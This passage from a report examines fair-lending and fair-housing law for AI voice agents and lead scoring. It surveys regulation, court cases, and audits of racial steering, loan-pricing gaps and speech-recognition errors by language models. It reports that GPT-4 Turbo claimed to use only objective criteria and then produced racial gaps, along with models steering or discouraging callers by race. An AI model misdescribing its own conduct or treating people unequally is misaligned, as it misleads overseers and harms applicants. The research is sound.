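The remark about white neighbors might well stop a Black buyer from pursuing a loan, which was enough under the old test. The new test is whether a reasonable person would expect the lender to treat her application worse, and a comment about the neighbors does not suggest that. The remark is still a serious problem for the builder because it is close to a textbook case of steering.

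Regulation B permits the advice about crime figures regardless of the caller's race. But an agent that gives it only to white callers, or only about Black neighborhoods, may be steering in violation of the Fair Housing Act. A lender that copies the CFPB's list of permitted statements into an agent's instructions could therefore violate that Act.

The CFPB and the attorneys general disagreed on a point relevant to the remark about proper English. The attorneys general warned that lenders could now mock people for a protected characteristic as long as the insult did not concern the credit decision. The CFPB denied this and pointed to its ban on expressing discriminatory preferences. But the example it cited covers statements to the general public, and a phone call reaches one person. The caller would probably have to show that the remark made her expect a refusal or a worse loan. Many people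 would draw that conclusion, but a lender would dispute it.

### Silence and the missing callback

Failing to call someone back is no longer discouragement under Regulation B, because the new definition requires a statement in words or images. This conclusion is an inference from the definition; the CFPB does not mention callbacks among its examples of business decisions that fall outside the ban. Under the old commentary, a regulator could have argued that a pattern of ignored leads was a discouraging "practice".

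The same reasoning covers selective follow-up. If an agent sends reminders to leads in one district but not in another, the reminders encourage the first group to apply, and under the new commentary they cannot discourage people who were not meant to receive them. The CFPB defines intended recipients as anyone the lender could reasonably expect to receive the statement. A text message has one intended recipient, while a recorded greeting on a public phone line is presumably meant for everyone who calls.

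The CFPB maintains that discrimination before an application "remains addressable" under Regulation B, but it is hard to see how the regulation would cover a lender that says nothing to people who have not yet applied. The Fair Housing Act is now the main federal protection for those people.

### What a lender "should know" about its agent's words

A lender that uses a language model instead of its own script might argue that it could not have known about a discouraging remark, because the model composes its sentences during the call and nobody at the lender may ever read them.

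That argument probably misreads the rule. The lender must know, or should know, how a statement would affect a reasonable person, but the rule does not separately require that it knew its agent had made the statement. The CFPB describes the test in terms of what "an objective creditor" would know and adds that a lender "cannot feign ignorance of the statement's effect". On this reading, the agent's words are the lender's own statement, and the test is whether a sensible lender who heard them would recognize their effect, as one obviously would with "I wouldn't bother applying".

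A lender could argue that nobody can know the effect of a sentence they have never seen. The CFPB refused a related request from industry groups, which worried about liability for innocent remarks and wanted the ban limited to statements made with actual knowledge of their effect. The Bureau left disputes over what a lender should have known to whoever decides the facts of the case.

Even if a court accepted the lender's reply as a defense, the facts would often defeat it. A lender with transcripts of every call could have discovered the remark. If a caller complained in March and the agent made the same remark in June, the lender had actual notice. The defense is most plausible for a rare remark that careful testing did not reveal, and a lender that never tested its agent would struggle to use it.

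### The Townstone case

The most important court decision on discouragement concerns human speech. In 2020 the CFPB sued Townstone Financial, a small Chicago mortgage company, over remarks on its radio show and podcast. The hosts had talked about crime on the South Side, the police, and a local grocery store they called "Jungle Jewel". The Bureau argued that such remarks would discourage Black people from applying for loans, and that Townstone received very few applications from them.

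A district judge dismissed the case in 2023 because ECOA protects "applicants", and people who only hear a radio show have not applied for anything. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reversed in July 2024. It held that Regulation B's ban on discouraging prospective applicants was consistent with ECOA because Congress had given the regulator broad power to write rules to prevent evasion of the law.

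Townstone settled in November 2024 for $105,000. In March 2025, the CFPB, under new leadership, joined Townstone in asking the court to cancel the settlement and return the money, but the judge refused that June.

Some commenters observed that the CFPB's new list of permitted statements closely matches what the company's hosts had talked about, and argued that the rule contradicts the Seventh Circuit's decision. The CFPB answers that the court confirmed its discretion over the ban, and that it has used that discretion to narrow the ban. The answer is persuasive on that point, because a court can uphold a broad rule without requiring one. The decision still matters to lenders because it supports protecting people who have not applied, and a future CFPB could rely on it to restore the old wording.

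### HUD's retreat from disparate impact

In January HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule, which sets out how to prove a Fair Housing Act violation from a practice's effects. HUD adopted the rule in 2013, issued a narrower version in 2020 that a federal court in Massachusetts blocked before it took effect, and restored the original in 2023. The public had until February 13 to comment on the proposal. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

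An April 2025 executive order told agencies to reduce disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB now states that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. HUD could hardly say the same of the Fair Housing Act after *Inclusive Communities*, and argues instead that the question belongs to the courts. It also points out that its rule does not give an up-to-date account of the law, because courts no longer defer to its interpretations and case law keeps developing.

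HUD says the deletion would not change anyone's rights or obligations. The right to sue would largely remain, since renters and fair housing groups could still bring disparate-impact cases under the Supreme Court's decision. But they would lose a settled, written test, and judges in different parts of the country could apply different ones. The proposal would not change HUD's regulations on steering, discriminatory statements, false claims about availability, or questions about disability.

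Enforcement has changed more than the law. In 2025 HUD told its fair housing staff to prioritize cases with strong evidence of intentional discrimination. It also withdrew its 2024 guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to the use of AI in tenant screening and digital advertising. Under the screening guidance, landlords were responsible for decisions they delegated to a vendor's software. They still are, because HUD's liability regulation covers the conduct of a landlord's agents.

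HUD is now unlikely to investigate a landlord over an AI leasing agent based on statistics alone. But if a transcript proves that the agent told a mother the building prefers adults, a complaint doesn't need a theory of disparate impact.

Many discrimination cases also start with private fair housing groups, whose testers pose as renters or buyers. All three of the leasing cases against technology companies and call centers began with such tests or with a group's investigation. HUD funds many of these groups and planned to overhaul the grants in a way that would have cut off more than 100 of them (Glover, 2026, *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling*). On August 26 a federal judge blocked the plan because HUD had failed to justify such a sharp change (Williams, 2026, *Judge blocks HUD overhaul of fair housing grants*). For now, the ruling allows the groups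 most likely to test AI leasing agents to keep operating.

Sixteen states and the District of Columbia also sued HUD over funding for fair housing enforcement concerning characteristics such as sexual orientation. They have agreed to drop the suit, according to Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes*.

### The suits against the CFPB rule

NFHA sued on May 27 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It was joined by Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders find discrimination in their decisions and models. The companies' role is unusual and may help the case, because a plaintiff must show a concrete injury to sue. The four allege that the two companies are already losing work as lenders cut back on fair lending analysis.

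The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB contradicted ECOA, failed to identify any real problem with the old regulation, and did not properly weigh the costs. They also object to a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving. They separately claim that Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director, holds the post unlawfully and so could not issue the rule. On discouragement, they argue that the CFPB has decided whether innocent-sounding remarks are coded, which is a question for judges and juries.

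The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued on October 29 in the federal district court in Massachusetts to challenge all three parts of the rule (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). No court appears to have ruled on either suit by early December.

The CFPB wrote the rule so that if a court strikes down one part, the others can stay in effect. A judge might restore the old discouragement standard and leave the change on disparate impact in place, or do the reverse. Lenders would be unwise to rebuild an agent around the new wording while this is unsettled. An agent that meets the old standard also meets the new one. The old standard requires little beyond not discouraging people, and lenders already have commercial reasons not to discourage them.

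The CFPB's capacity is also in dispute. The administration tried to fire nearly two-thirds of the Bureau's staff, but in June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an injunction against the cuts, according to *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026). The ruling keeps the staff who could bring cases in place, but the Bureau's leaders still decide which cases to bring.

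### What the states can do

On September 17, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices will keep enforcing them. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

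Federal law lets states enforce ECOA and Regulation B against lenders, but they would have to enforce the regulation as the CFPB has amended it, which is one reason the attorneys general opposed the rule. They can also enforce their own laws, which the CFPB cannot rewrite. The CFPB acknowledges that some state laws impose disparate-impact liability but declined to advise lenders on how to comply with them.

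California's housing discrimination statute, which also covers home loans, expressly allows claims based on discriminatory effect. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover both housing and lending. If a lender uses the same callback threshold for leads nationwide, that threshold may therefore be lawful under ECOA but open to challenge in California or New Jersey.

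In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its use of an AI underwriting model. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test the model for disparate impact, and it objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing. The case concerned applications, but an agent that drops leads after one disqualifying answer applies the same kind of rule earlier in the process.

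Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 that covered lending and housing, then in 2025 postponed its effective date. Companies that operate there should check the law's current text and when it takes effect before planning around it. State laws on source-of-income discrimination, which determined the outcome of the leasing cases, are more settled and apply even to an agent's first answer.

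### How long a call can lead to a lawsuit

A conversation with a lead can create liability that remains after the officials who chose not to pursue it have left office. The deadline for a claim depends on how the person brings it.

| Route | Time limit | Last date for a call on August 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to HUD | One year | August 2027 |
| Private suit under the Fair Housing Act | Two years, not counting time when a HUD complaint is pending | August 2028 |
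| Suit under ECOA | Five years | August 2031 |

The present administration's term ends in January 2029. An ECOA suit over this call could be filed more than two years after that, when the CFPB may have new leadership and interpret the law differently. Private suits under the Fair Housing Act have an earlier deadline, but they have never required HUD's approval.

HUD may be giving some people less time to use its complaint process. Under a new HUD order on disability complaints, some residents' deadline passed before they moved in, according to *NFHA strongly condemns HUD's rollback of rights for disabled residents* (Smith, 2026). Disability accounted for 54.6% of the more than 32,000 housing discrimination complaints in 2024, so deadlines for disability complaints affect a large share of cases.

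ECOA protects a lender that acted in good faith and in conformity with a CFPB rule, even if the policy later changes or a court strikes the rule down. A lender that relied on the 2026 wording could use this defense for calls made while the rule was in force. The defense would not cover intentional discrimination, which the rule does not permit, or claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

The CFPB applies the new wording only from July 21, 2026, so the old standard still governs anything an agent said before that date. For a call on July 20, 2026, the five-year limitations period runs until July 2031. Lenders that deployed voice agents in 2024 and 2025 have the largest exposure under the old rules, because any statement that would discourage a reasonable person on a prohibited basis was then enough for a violation.

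## How a voice agent comes to steer, discourage or mishear callers

An AI agent can treat callers unequally even if its instructions are lawful. The language model may guess a caller's race, religion, family status or national origin and change what it suggests or how it talks. The speech recognizer may also mishear some callers more often than others, so the agent relies on wrong answers.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers send prompts or recordings to a model and compare the replies. None of the language-model audits below tested an agent that a lender or landlord was using with real callers. The clearest example from a deployed product is PERQ's leasing assistant, which allegedly turned away voucher holders, but it was applying a landlord's policy. Speech recognition is better documented because researchers have tested the commercial services that companies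 buy.

### What the agent can tell about a caller

The agent's design partly determines how much information the language model receives about a caller. In a three-part design like Better's, the model receives only a transcript. A speech-to-speech model processes the audio directly, so it keeps cues such as accent and apparent gender, as *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) explains.

| Clue | Three-part design | Speech-to-speech design |
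|---|---|---|
| Name or address in the lead's record | Available if the lender supplies it | Available if the lender supplies it |
| Details the caller mentions, such as children or a voucher | Available | Available |
| Grammar and word choice typical of a dialect | Available, unless the recognizer changes the words | Available |
| Accent, pitch and apparent age | Not available, but can cause transcription errors | Available |

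A lender can keep names and addresses out of the model's instructions, but callers can still reveal protected characteristics in conversation. A woman who mentions her church, her three children and her cousins in Lagos reveals her probable religion, family status and national origin without being asked.

People make similar guesses from voices. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes research from 1999 in which listeners identified a speaker's race from a single word more often than chance. In the same research, one man phoned landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, he got far fewer appointments when he used African American or Chicano English.

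### Steering toward neighborhoods

Steering seems most likely when a caller asks an open question. Suppose a buyer gives an agent her budget and asks which parts of Chicago she should consider. If the company's database does not contain an answer, the model relies on associations from its training text, which describes a segregated city. A clue to her race can then change the answer.

In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) at the National Fair Housing Alliance told each of seven models to act as a real estate agent and recommend five ZIP codes to a homebuyer from out of state. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or left race out. Some gave no other details, while others added a preference, such as a short commute or good schools. A third set also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities before answering. The tests covered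 Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York and produced 20,160 data points.

The researchers then compared how often a model recommended each ZIP code with the share of its residents who were of the buyer's race. A correlation near 1 means that the model strongly favored areas where more people shared the buyer's race, and a negative one means that it favored areas where fewer did. These are the statistically significant results for Black buyers:

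| City | Prompt gave only the buyer's race | Prompt added a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Grok 2: 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 0.55; GPT-4o: 0.46 |
| Houston | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 0.55 | Grok 2: −0.41; Llama 3.1: −0.24 |
| Los Angeles | Mistral Large: 0.90; GPT-4o: 0.60; Claude Sonnet 3.7: 0.57 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.58; Claude Sonnet 3.7: 0.42 |
| New York | Llama 3.1: 0.37 | Mistral Large: 0.39; Claude Sonnet 3.7: 0.38 |

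Adding a preference to the prompt often changed which models steered, and sometimes changed the direction of the steering. In Houston, Grok and Llama recommended areas with fewer Black residents when the prompt included a preference. Grok also reversed direction for Hispanic buyers in New York, from 0.40 to −0.41. The researchers suggest that rapid gentrification may help explain Houston's results, but they did not test this.

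Across all three groups, 63 of the 252 combinations of model, group, city and prompt showed significant correlations. At the usual 5% threshold, about 13 would be expected by chance alone, so most of these results are probably not due to chance. But the other three quarters of the combinations showed no significant steering, so a company that tests its agent only in New York learns little about how it will behave in Houston.

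The study used models that are now well behind the best available, and its prompts stated the buyer's race, though few callers mention theirs. It shows how a model may use a caller's race, but not how often a phone agent would infer it.

Liu, So and colleagues (2024) audited GPT-4 in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, using 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in the ten largest US cities where minorities form a majority. GPT-4 steered people by race and directed minority homeseekers toward neighborhoods that scored lower on an index of opportunity. When a prompt did not mention race, the recommendations most resembled those for white people, a pattern the researchers called "default whiteness".

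*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models a similar task, in which each model chose from a list of 20 neighborhoods per city for a Black or white user. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to show wider racial gaps in the quality of the neighborhoods they recommended, even though they gave less racist answers to a standard questionnaire about racial attitudes. A landlord therefore learns little by asking an agent whether it discriminates.

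The most recent test found that identity had almost no effect. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5 as rental advisers in New York. Each model picked five apartments from up to 120 real listings for each of 150 invented renters, who had a budget, a number of bedrooms and a commute limit. The request included either no identity clue, a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name, or a mention of a housing voucher.

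Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. In the other, the apartments Claude recommended to voucher holders were $27.60 a month cheaper. Another 105 comparisons of the neighborhoods the models chose also showed no significant difference, and no model refused to help.

Several differences between Lo's study and the earlier ones could explain this. Lo used newer models, signaled race through names, and gave the models facts to compare, such as rents and commute times. Jung and colleagues also supplied a fixed list and still found steering, so a list alone does not prevent it. Models may rely less on stereotypes when the listings contain the information they need to answer, but these studies cannot confirm that.

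Lo warns that the result does not extend to open-ended searches. A leasing agent that only chooses among its landlord's vacancies has a task that resembles the one in Lo's experiment, while an agent that answers "Where should I live?" has a task closer to the one in the experiment by Samad and colleagues.

Lo's models also missed better apartments for everyone. For 39% of the apartments they recommended, the same list included another that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. When Lo offered ten suitable apartments, 93.7% of answers included the cheapest one, but only 53.5% did when Lo offered eighty. An agent that skips good apartments at random can give two identical callers different lists without steering either of them. A landlord needs to know how much the agent's answers vary by chance before attributing a difference to a caller's name.

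### Callers who ask for a "safe" area or "people like us"

Words such as "safe" and "community" have no fixed meaning, so the model has to interpret them. One buyer in the tests by Samad and colleagues was a family with two small children that wanted a quiet area, good schools, nearby parks and a strong sense of safety and community. In Chicago, when the family was Black, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet guided it to majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on the researchers' opportunity index. The models mostly recommended the North Side, which generally scored higher, when the family was white or Hispanic or the prompt did not mention race.

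The versions of the family used the same words and differed only in race, so an agent that did this with real buyers would clearly be steering them. Requests based on budget, house type and a 30-minute commute generally produced no steering, except in Houston.

A caller who asks to live near "people like us" is inviting the agent to steer, and HUD's definition of steering has no exception for callers who want it. To answer the request literally, the agent would have to guess which group the caller belongs to and then choose neighborhoods by the race, religion or family status of their residents. If a man named Ahmed asks to live near people like him, the agent might recommend homes around a mosque when he meant other young engineers.

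None of these audits tested that phrase. An AI agent can do what a good human agent would do and ask what the caller wants in practical terms, such as the rent, the commute or the distance to a particular place. If Ahmed then names a mosque and asks for homes within a mile of it, the agent only has to measure a distance, which is much safer than choosing the mosque for him.

### Steering toward worse loans

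Researchers have mostly tested whether models approve loans rather than which loan products an agent mentions in conversation. The results are still relevant because a model that treats one of two identical borrowers as riskier may also suggest more expensive loans to that borrower.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four small open models each assess two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. The applicant's finances were the same in both versions. One version kept the original neighborhood, which was majority-Black, majority-Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. The other substituted the income level and minority share of a mostly white neighborhood with a similar income in the same metropolitan area.

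In all 15 combinations of state and group, Llama 3.1 8B denied applications significantly more often when the same applicants were in minority neighborhoods rather than white ones. In New York, it denied 54.7% of applications for Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0% for white neighborhoods. A version of Llama with extra training in finance had significant gaps in 13 combinations, Qwen2.5 7B had them in 11, and Mistral 7B had almost none. These gaps probably overstate the risk for a sales agent, because the prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender has no reason to tell its agent.

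Names and cities are more realistic clues, and they have smaller effects. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, used 1,000 real applications, varying the applicant's credit score and the clue to race. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate, it replied that it relied on objective criteria. It then produced these gaps:

| Clue to race | Gap in approval rate | Gap in suggested interest rate |
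|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants | 0.35 points higher |
| Black or white name | 1.3 points lower for Black names | 0.10 points higher |
| City with the state's largest or smallest share of Black residents | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher in the city with the largest share |

On an average loan of $334,000, the gap for names would cost a borrower about $20 a month. The gaps were wider for applicants with lower credit scores, who also face the greatest danger from subprime loans. Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also suggested higher rates for Black applicants when the application stated their race.

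Telling a model to be fair gave inconsistent results. Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated its approval gap and cut its interest rate gap by about 60%, but instructing it to comply with fair lending law was less effective. In the smaller models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, similar instructions did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with Black or white names. It found racial bias in the models' internal processing but not in their decisions.

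The quality of advice also depends on what people ask. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that simulated customers accumulated more wealth when the advice responded to prompts written by men, people with more financial knowledge or experienced AI users. This suggests that an agent can serve some callers worse if it only answers their questions. A lead who has never heard of down payment assistance will not ask about it, so the agent should mention it to everyone who might qualify.

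### Discouraging callers without refusing them

An agent can discourage a caller by making the next step harder or less appealing. It might demand pay stubs from one caller before discussing rates, suggest credit counseling to another before anyone has checked her credit, or answer a third caller's questions briefly and doubtfully.

In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus responded to nearly all the applications that described the borrower as white, but only 74% of those that described the borrower as Black, even after up to ten attempts. When it did not give a recommendation, it often objected to the mention of race and suggested speaking with a qualified loan officer. This probably came from training meant to prevent discrimination, but in a real conversation it would have made some Black borrowers take an extra step that few white borrowers would have faced.

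Agarwal and colleagues found that when a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version. Even for Mistral, which had almost no gap in its decisions, this difference was statistically significant in 12 of 15 combinations. Llama's largest gap was an average of 2.46 reasons compared with 2.27. The difference is small, but applicants have to address each reason before they reapply, and a test of approval rates alone would miss the extra reasons.

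A voice agent can also answer every caller but vary its tone. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, asking each question as eight imaginary people who differed by age, gender and whether they were born in the United States. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more with younger men. The equivalent on a mortgage call would be telling one borrower "You should apply this week" and another "You might want to consider whether applying makes sense."

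The evidence on voices is mixed. *The Voice Behind the Words* used voice cloning to present the same words to three speech models in six English accents and in male- and female-sounding voices. Across 2,880 interactions, voices with Eastern European accents got less helpful answers, especially when they sounded female. Human judges saw clearer differences between accents than AI judges did, so a lender that uses AI to grade its agent's calls may miss some of the problem.

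*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that a speaker's accent and gender changed the recommendations of 12 audio models, by an amount that depended heavily on the task. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models were relatively unaffected by a speaker's gender, but that the language spoken and the order of the answer options changed their answers considerably. The results may differ because *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* used multiple-choice questions with correct answers, while *VIBE* asked for open-ended recommendations, which leave more room for stereotypes and are closer to a sales call.

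The wording of a transcript can affect how a model judges a person, even with no audible accent. Abdullah and Orji tested 260 statements, each written in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They put each statement into prompts about judging a tenant, neighbor or roommate, and measured how strongly ten open models associated it with positive or negative adjectives. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English scored better than Standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal.

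Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared how language models respond to African American English and Standard American English. Most of the models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits than people had associated with African Americans in any survey since the 1930s. The models were more positive when a text stated the person's race. Training on human feedback, which companies use to make models more acceptable, widened the gap between the models' responses to stated race and to dialect.

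In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. They collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models to requests about subjects such as politics and religion. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the user wrote in African American English or Singaporean English. The answers to dialect users were slightly closer to the reference texts, but less sanitized on sensitive subjects.

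These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A model might readily answer a caller who speaks African American English and still rate them a worse prospect. The lower rating could matter more in lead triage, since the caller never sees it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may be more biased when it ranks several callers together than when it assesses each one separately. None of the studies tested whether this bias changes decisions in deployed systems.

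A script can also screen people out even if the model is unbiased, as in the alleged refusals of voucher holders. The model adds a risk if it applies a lawful script unevenly, for example by accepting "about two years" as one caller's time in a job but pressing another for exact dates. None of these experiments measured uneven questioning or referrals to credit counseling.

### Mishearing callers

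A speech recognizer can disadvantage callers without inferring who they are. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested commercial speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found higher error rates for African American speakers than for white speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarizes this study and later ones. In research on four dialects in the Pacific Northwest, white speakers had the lowest error rate, followed by speakers of African American, Yakama and Chicano English. Another study found that recognizers performed worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

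Voice agents mishear speakers of African American English mainly because their training data contains mostly standard English from white speakers. Some errors come from pronunciation, such as leaving off the final "d" in "cold", according to *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025). Others come from grammar. In African American English, "I be working weekends" means the speaker regularly works weekends. If a recognizer changes this to "I'm working weekends", a mortgage agent may treat regular overtime as a one-off.

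Newer speech recognizers still transcribe some speakers less accurately than others. Whisper, OpenAI's recognizer, is more accurate with North American accents than with British or Australian ones, according to research reviewed by *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026). An audit of popular commercial services also found that accuracy was related to the geopolitical standing of a speaker's country of birth.

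*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine speech recognizers on about 43,000 recordings and found that building a large language model into a recognizer did not widen racial gaps in error rates. The fairest of the competitive systems included a large language model, but that system's error rate for the worst-served ethnic group was still 2.28 times its rate for the best-served group.

Whisper also added words that nobody had said, and in its large-v3 version these additions reached 9.62% on Indian-accented speech. Adding silence to recordings widened Whisper's gap between accents by up to 4.64 times. This could be a particular problem on mortgage calls, because callers often go quiet while they look for a pay stub or a loan statement. Very poor audio narrowed the gaps, but only because the recognizers did badly with everyone.

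The same study compared speakers by age, gender and first language, but its main findings concern ethnicity and accent. None of these studies reported results for people with speech impairments. People who stammer, or whose speech is slurred after a stroke, probably sound unlike most training recordings, so a company should expect more errors with them until its own tests show otherwise.

### How small errors add up

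A lender needs to know how often its agent records a wrong answer in a field that affects the outcome. Word error rate does not measure this, because it combines harmless errors, such as a missed "um", with errors that can lose a caller a loan, such as a wrong word in an income figure.

Suppose an agent needs five answers from a caller: income, monthly debts, credit standing, down payment and house price. If it gets each one wrong 2% of the time, 9.6% of calls contain at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵). If it gets each one wrong 6% of the time for callers with a particular accent, 26.6% of their calls contain at least one error.

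These rates are illustrations and do not come from a deployed agent. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. In practice, a bad phone line or an unfamiliar accent may cause several errors in the same call, which would mean fewer affected calls but more errors in each.

Some errors don't change the result, but if one in five of the affected calls ended in a false disqualification, the agent would wrongly reject about 19 of every 1,000 callers in the first group and 53 in the second. The speech recognizer would cause this gap even if the language model and the lender's rules treated everyone identically.

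Here is how one such error could happen. Rosa wants a mortgage that would cost $1,600 a month and already pays $500 a month on other debts. The lender limits total debt payments to 45% of income. When the agent asks about her income, she says, "I get twenty-eight hundred, twice a month." The speech recognizer misses the word "twice".

| Step | Correct answer | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
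| Monthly income | $5,600 | $2,800 |
| Total monthly debt payments | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 37.5% | 75% |
| Result | Within the limit | Over the limit |

An income of $2,800 a month is common enough that there is no obvious reason for the language model or the loan engine to flag it. The engine calculates the ratio correctly, and the agent tells Rosa that the lender could not approve the loan. She may conclude that she cannot afford a home.

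The lender now owes Rosa a denial notice. A notice that lists her debt-to-income ratio as the reason would accurately describe the lender's decision, but it does not have to show the income figure the agent used. Rosa might notice the mistake if she calculated the ratio herself, but many people would accept the stated reason.

A lender that reviews only transcripts would also miss the error, because the transcript shows the same $2,800 a month. To find it, someone would have to listen to the recording or compare the agent's figure with Rosa's pay stubs, which the lender would not normally request from a caller it had already turned away.

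## When lead scoring and routing have an unlawful disparate impact

Rosa heard a refusal and could have questioned it, but a lead with a low score usually hears nothing, because the score only determines whom a loan officer or leasing agent calls first. An AI agent that understands every caller and speaks to them all the same way can still pass far fewer members of one group to a human.

### How a lead score works

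A lead score estimates how likely a person is to become a customer. To build one, a seller chooses a target to predict, usually whether past leads took out a loan or signed a lease. It then chooses features, facts about each lead that might predict the target. A statistical model calculates a weight for each feature. Leads that score above a cut-off set by the seller get a quick call from a human, and the others wait or get automated messages.

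Logistic regression is one of the simplest models for scoring leads. It adds up the weights that apply to a lead and converts the total, T, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−T). Suppose a mortgage lender uses the invented weights below to score Paul and Denise, who have the same income, savings and credit standing.

| Feature | Weight | Paul | Denise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
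| Lives in a ZIP code with many past sales | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Filled in the web form during office hours | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| First call with the agent lasted over three minutes | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Has a prepaid or internet phone number | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Total | | −1.1 | −3.7 |
| Estimated chance of a sale | | 25% | 2% |

With a cut-off of 10%, a loan officer calls Paul within the hour and may never call Denise. The score does not include race, or the income, savings and credit standing that make Paul and Denise equally good prospects.

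Each feature can work against a group. ZIP code is the most obvious example because race and address are correlated in most US cities. Phone type may disadvantage recent immigrants because prepaid phones are easier to get without a US credit record. Submission time can disadvantage people who cannot use a phone at work, since they tend to fill in forms at night. Call length partly reflects the agent's performance. If its speech recognizer often misunderstands an accent, the caller may give up early, and the score then counts the short call as a lack of interest.

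Routing can have a disparate impact even without a score. If a lender has thirty loan officers who speak only English and two who also speak Spanish, callers who need to speak Spanish will wait longer. A landlord that moves voucher holders to the end of the queue mostly delays Black renters in a state like Illinois, where most voucher holders are Black.

The outcome a lead-scoring model is trained to predict can cause more disparity than the features it uses. Suppose a lender's staff called 80% of leads from the north side of a city within an hour, but only 30% of leads from the mostly Black south side. In both areas, 10% of leads who were called within an hour took out a loan, compared with 2% of the rest. Overall, 8.4% of north-side leads would have become customers (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%), but only 4.4% of south-side leads (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%). A model trained on the lender's records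 would score north-side leads almost twice as high, although the only difference was how quickly the lender called them.

If the lender then set its cut-off at 6%, it would quickly call every north-side lead and no south-side leads. The next year's records would show sales rates of 10% on the north side and 2% on the south side, which would seem to confirm the model's predictions. The lender could break this cycle by quickly calling a small random sample of leads regardless of score. In this example, the sample would show a 10% sales rate on both sides of the city, so location would not help the model predict sales.

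Deleting the ZIP code is a less reliable fix. The model may infer much of the same information from phone type, time of day and call length, and it would still be predicting the wrong target.

### What a plaintiff must prove

An unequal callback rate is not unlawful by itself. Now that the CFPB reads ECOA as excluding disparate impact, the main federal authority on disparate-impact claims is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* A Dallas nonprofit had sued the state agency that awards tax credits for low-income housing, arguing that the way it allocated credits kept Dallas segregated. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, but for only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were.

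The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Section 3604(a) forbids sellers and landlords to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race or certain other traits. The Court reasoned that the quoted phrase refers to the results of an action. Section 3605, which covers mortgages, lacks that phrase and bans "discrimination" in making loans available. The Court noted that it had read similar wording in another law to include disparate impact.

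HUD's 2013 rule, which HUD reinstated in 2023, divides a case into three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that a practice "caused or predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

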